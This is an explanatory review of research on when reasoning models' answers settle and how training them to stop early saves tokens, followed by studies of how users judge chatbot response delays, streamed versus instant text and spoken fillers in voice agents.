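On easier mathematics problems, models often stop changing their answer much sooner. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, made a small Qwen model answer at many points along its MATH-500 traces. In 87.8% of the traces, it reached a right answer early and gave the same answer at every later point. In half of those traces, it reached that answer within the first 21% of the text. The commitment boundary that Scalena's group measured came later in gpt-oss-20b, so the timing depends on the model and the definition as well as the problem.

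Only the finished trace shows that an answer has settled. In one of the Settle examples, the model reached the right answer of 107 degrees, changed it to 106, and later returned to 107. Stopping at the first right answer would have worked there, but a model can't follow that rule without knowing which answer is right.

### Whether models can stop sooner

Brown and colleagues trained the model to recognise when its answer had settled. They took up to 40 points in each of 1,000 traces and labelled each point "stop" if the answer there matched all later answers, and "continue" otherwise. The training made the model's end-of-reasoning token more probable at the "stop" points. A wrong answer that never changed also counted as settled, so the training covered some failed attempts.

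| Version, on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.2% | 4,829 |
| Original model, cut off at 4,096 tokens | 87.7% | 3,115 |
| Model trained to stop | 94.7% | 2,904 |

The trained model used 40% fewer tokens and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, while the fixed limit lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A limit cuts off long attempts that would have succeeded. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) likewise found that an early length limit removes many traces that would have recovered from a mistake.

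The method gave mixed results on other tests. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.4% on one set of olympiad problems but fell from 48.2% to 44.5% on a set called Minerva, where the model used about half as many tokens. The exit detector that Scalena and colleagues trained on mathematics problems also transferred poorly to logic puzzles, where it saved 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

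Before training, the probability of the end-of-reasoning token was almost useless for identifying settled right answers. Among points at the same length, its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.81 after training. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who conclude that models already have an implicit sense of when to stop. Their method explores several continuations at once and keeps those with the highest average token probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, it raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened responses by about a quarter. This shows that a model's probabilities can help find short, good traces among many, but it doesn't establish that the model can detect, partway through an ordinary trace, that its work is done.

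A shorter reasoning trace may contain better reasoning, or the model may only have stopped sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested these explanations by comparing traces at the same length. Completed low- and medium-effort traces from two gpt-oss models led to the right answer 14 to 26 percentage points more often than high-effort traces cut to the same length. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from cases where the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort one had not. When both were unfinished, accuracy did not clearly differ. High effort could still be more accurate if the model was allowed to finish.

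Telling Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer improved its unfinished reasoning. At 512 tokens, its accuracy on a broad set of academic questions rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. The gain was 2.7 points when the traces with and without the instruction were both unfinished, and it was small and uncertain by 2,048 tokens. Stating a token limit had less effect. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the typical trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens, so the model was not adjusting the length of its reasoning to the limit.

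Carlon and colleagues also took unfinished Qwen traces that led to a wrong answer and let the model continue reasoning. It then answered correctly 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% when it had to answer at once. It kept the original wrong answer in 36% to 56% of cases.

Wang proposes assigning random token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, long failed attempts could be a side effect of a policy that succeeds more often overall. The cut traces suggest that this is partly true of hard science questions, but that on MATH-500 models could omit much of the text they write after their answer stops changing.

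## How users interpret response delays and spoken fillers

Users notice how long they wait for an answer, but they usually can't tell whether the extra text a model writes was worth the time. The wait depends partly on queues and hardware, yet people may still treat it as information about the answer. They might take a slow answer as a sign that the program is being careful or that it is struggling. They might also give the program credit for work they can see, however long it takes. These three interpretations predict different reactions when the same answer appears all at once instead of word by word, and when a word-by-word answer takes longer to finish.

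| What people might believe | Answer appears all at once | Answer takes longer to finish |
|---|---|---|
| A slow answer is careful | Rated worse | Rated better |
| A slow answer is a sign of incompetence | Rated the same or better | Rated worse |
| Visible work matters, time does not | Rated worse | Rated the same |

### Work that people can see

The idea that people value a service more when they can see it working comes from research on websites. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for flights on a simulated travel site. Some got results instantly, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which airline sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone got the same flights. People who saw the search valued the service more than those who saw only the bar (5.36 against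 4.96 on a seven-point scale). Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. The table shows how many chose the slow site.

| Wait on the slow site | Search shown | Only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Each condition had only about 30 people, so 62% is not clearly more than half. The difference between the columns is stronger evidence that showing the work made people more willing to wait.

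Buell and Norton call this effect the labor illusion, because the appearance of effort mattered more than the amount of work. In another experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds. On average, they guessed that it had searched 53 sites, while people who had watched the search guessed 28. But the people who saw the list valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13).

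Visible effort can also lower ratings when the result is poor. When a simulated dating site spent 15 seconds visibly searching and then offered an unattractive match, people rated the site at 2.47, compared with 3.24 when a similar match appeared instantly. A chatbot that displays a long reasoning trace and then gives a poor answer might also receive lower ratings, though these experiments did not involve chatbots.

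### Slow predictions from people and algorithms

The best evidence that slowness can look like incompetence comes from *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), which reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In one, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and rated the accuracy of sales predictions from a colleague or an algorithm. They read that each prediction arrived quickly or slowly, in phrases such as "after a long pause". The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

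| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

People thought that slower predictions had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm made them. But about four-fifths considered the task difficult for a person, and a similar share considered it easy for an algorithm. Extra effort made a colleague's prediction seem more accurate, but not an algorithm's.

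The loss for slow algorithms was small in that study, but slowness affected people's decisions in another. 200 people each saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and chose three, earning a small bonus for each correct one. Although the speeds were assigned at random, 63.5% of the chosen predictions were fast ones, which had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

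The effect also depends on how hard the task seems. In two smaller studies, Efendić and colleagues told people whether each prediction was easy or very difficult. People rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult and, in one of the studies, as less accurate when it was easy. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, also found that slowness can help, and suggest that speed may be the wrong goal when an algorithm assists with an important decision such as parole.

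Task difficulty may also explain why a delay made human answers seem worse to listeners in Brennan and Williams's experiment. The speakers were answering general-knowledge questions, where a person either remembers the answer or doesn't, so a delay suggests doubt, whereas a delay before a sales forecast suggests the effort of working it out.

One weakness of this research is that participants only read descriptions of the delays, such as "after a long pause", instead of watching an empty screen.

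### A delay before the first word

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 American adults used a GPT-4o chatbot for three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The researchers assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The rest of the answer then appeared at the same speed for everyone, and the chatbot showed no "thinking" label during the wait.

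| Delay | Share who noticed a delay | Average rating of thoughtfulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 |

People rated answers as less thoughtful when they arrived after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20, although the same model wrote them all. Ratings of thoughtfulness did not differ detectably between 9 and 20 seconds. People also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but no other difference in usefulness was significant. The usefulness result is weaker because the researchers tested seven ratings, and one could easily differ by chance. The delay had no detectable effect on trust or on the number of prompts people sent.

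Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. One person wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

These results fit the idea that a slow answer looks careful, but only up to a point. The gain was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were also in no hurry, as Wen Yin, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper.

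### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used data from people asking their own questions on compar:IA, a French government website where a visitor sends one prompt to two unnamed models, compares the answers and can vote for one. The site's designers expected faster answers to do better, if speed had any effect.

From March 2026, the site stored answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same prompt, the site chose at random whether to show the visitor a new answer or a stored one. It streamed new answers, so the text appeared as the model wrote it. The developers had meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a software fault made them appear almost at once. They typically took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts.

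Stored answers won only 22% of the votes against new ones, excluding ties. After comparing answers to the same prompt, the researchers estimated that showing a stored answer immediately lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points.

Different wording can't explain this, because 265 of the stored texts received votes under both kinds of delivery. These texts won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters who gave reasons explained their reaction to the delivery as if it were a judgment of the content. They were less likely to call an answer complete when it appeared at once, and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect.

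Stored answers got fewer thumbs-up partly because users saw them appear at once while the other answer was still appearing gradually. When both answers in a pair were new, the thumbs-up rate was 5.6% per answer. The rate was 1.4 percentage points lower when both were stored, and 3.0 points lower for a stored answer shown beside a new one.

The prompts were not typical of what people ask chatbots. To qualify for the draw, a prompt had to match an earlier one, so many were short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers. The penalty appeared for both short and long answers, but it might differ for personal or unusual questions.

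### When a streamed answer takes longer

Chen and colleagues also tested whether time itself matters, using 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new. Long answers take longer to write, so they compared each answer's time with what was typical for the same model and amount of text. In simplified form, this measure of slowness is

$$s = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual time}}{\text{expected time}}\right)$$

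An answer that takes 40 seconds instead of the usual 20 has a slowness of ln 2, or about 0.69. Some of this slowness could still be related to the answer's content. A busy provider, however, slows every answer regardless of quality, so the researchers isolated the part of the slowness they could predict from how slowly the same model had answered other visitors that day.

Slower answers did not win more votes. Doubling the response time had an estimated effect of about −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest loss. Of the three ideas, these results best fit the one that visible work matters and time does not. Some voters may also have given slow answers credit for care while others marked them down out of impatience.

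Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around one or two minutes.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a site that gave people free access in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. Slower replies made users less likely to send another message. For the newer models, however, the estimate based on congestion was too uncertain to show an effect. People also stop asking when they have what they need, so users don't always lose something when they don't send a follow-up question.

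### Why the laboratory and field results differ

Tan's group found a benefit from waiting and Chen's group did not, but they studied different parts of the wait. The laboratory delay came before the first word. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have started writing, so a slow start by one model delays both answers and can't help or hurt it in the vote. The congestion analysis measured the total time to the last word.

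The waits also differed in length. In the laboratory, the benefit appeared between 2 and 9 seconds, with no further gain at 20. The typical answer on compar:IA took 20 seconds to complete, so a longer wait may have made no difference to most visitors. Visitors could also find an answer slightly more thoughtful without being more likely to vote for it.

The difference in follow-up questions probably arose because Tan's participants were paid to finish three tasks, while visitors to compar:IA could leave. Even in the laboratory, 12 people said they had changed how they used the chatbot because of the delays, for example by putting more into each prompt. Seven of the 12 were in the 20-second group.

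It is still unclear why people prefer text that appears gradually. They may take the gradual display as a sign of effort, as on the travel site, or find it easier to follow. Chen and colleagues propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If that weakened the preference, inferred effort would be the likelier cause.

### Fillers in synthetic speech

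A voice assistant can't show its answer appearing on a screen, and pauses are more noticeable in speech than in text. People usually answer one another in under a second, but a voice assistant may have to convert speech to text, generate a reply and convert it back to speech, which often takes longer. Designers can cover the delay with a spoken filler.

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested response delays and fillers in virtual reality. Each participant talked to nine characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character stood still, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The software chose these phrases at random, so they were unrelated to the model's confidence.

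The spoken fillers and gestures made the two longer waits seem shorter, while the loading icon had no significant effect. The fillers did not significantly change how competent the characters seemed. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites mixed earlier results. In one study, voice agents seemed less intelligent when they used fillers, and in another, gestures covered delays better than words did.

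Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, studied fillers that did not cover a delay. Participants and a computer voice took turns naming pictures on a grid and picking out the ones the other had named. For 30 people the voice spoke fluently, and for 26 it began with "uh" or "um". All the computer's speech was pre-recorded, though a "Finding partner..." screen made the connection seem live.

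People rated the voice's competence and dependability before and after the task. The ratings fell significantly for the fluent voice and stayed about the same for the one that said "um". The "um" therefore seems to have prevented a fall in the ratings rather than raised them above people's initial expectations. It did not significantly change how human or flexible the voice seemed.

Jacka and colleagues had expected the opposite, since "um" often signals difficulty. They suggest that "um" suited the task, in which each side could see pictures hidden from the other. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not interview the participants. The experiment was also small and used only one kind of disfluency.

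### Whether to add delays and fillers

The main argument for fillers is that they make conversation smoother. Supporters of deliberate delays argue that a short pause gives people time to think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which delays helped people reject bad advice from AI. They suggest that developers of writing and research tools might delay answers even when the model could respond faster. But only five of their own participants, all in the 9-second group, described using the wait productively, for example to plan their next question.

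The same researchers warn that a deliberate delay can deceive users, who can't check how long the model needed and may take the pause as evidence of reasoning that never happened. Another researcher, whom they cite, calls such delays "performative deliberation". Felicia Tan told Washington Square News that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful "could just make it slow". Beginners may be more easily misled than experts. Jacka and colleagues raise a similar concern about inserted "um"s in healthcare, education and finance, where people may rely on how competent a voice sounds.

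In the field evidence, slower answers received no detectable extra votes on compar:IA and led to fewer follow-up questions, so Chen and colleagues advise developers against slowing answers down to make them seem thoughtful. They do support testing whether stored answers should appear at a readable pace. This could help readers follow the text, but it might only raise their opinion of it.

Whether a filler is misleading depends on what it conveys to the listener. If "um" signals a delay, as Clark and Fox Tree argue, then an "um" before a real network delay is accurate, but the pre-recorded "um"s in Jacka's experiment were not. "Hmm, let's see" with a hand on the chin also suggests thinking, even when the cause is a slow connection. "One moment" would fill the same gap without suggesting that.

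Developers could also connect fillers to the model's internal confidence, which neither speech experiment did. Suppose an assistant gets 20% of its answers wrong, and says "um" before 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Then 60% of the answers with an "um" would be wrong, compared with 10% of those without. If it said "um" at random, 20% would be wrong in both groups.

Such a system would need a good measure of its confidence before it began to speak. It could compare several sampled answers, but this takes extra computation and could itself cause the delay that the "um" signals. Users would also have to treat the "um" as a reason to check the answer. The people in Jacka's experiment did not think less of a voice that said "um", so they might not take it as a warning.
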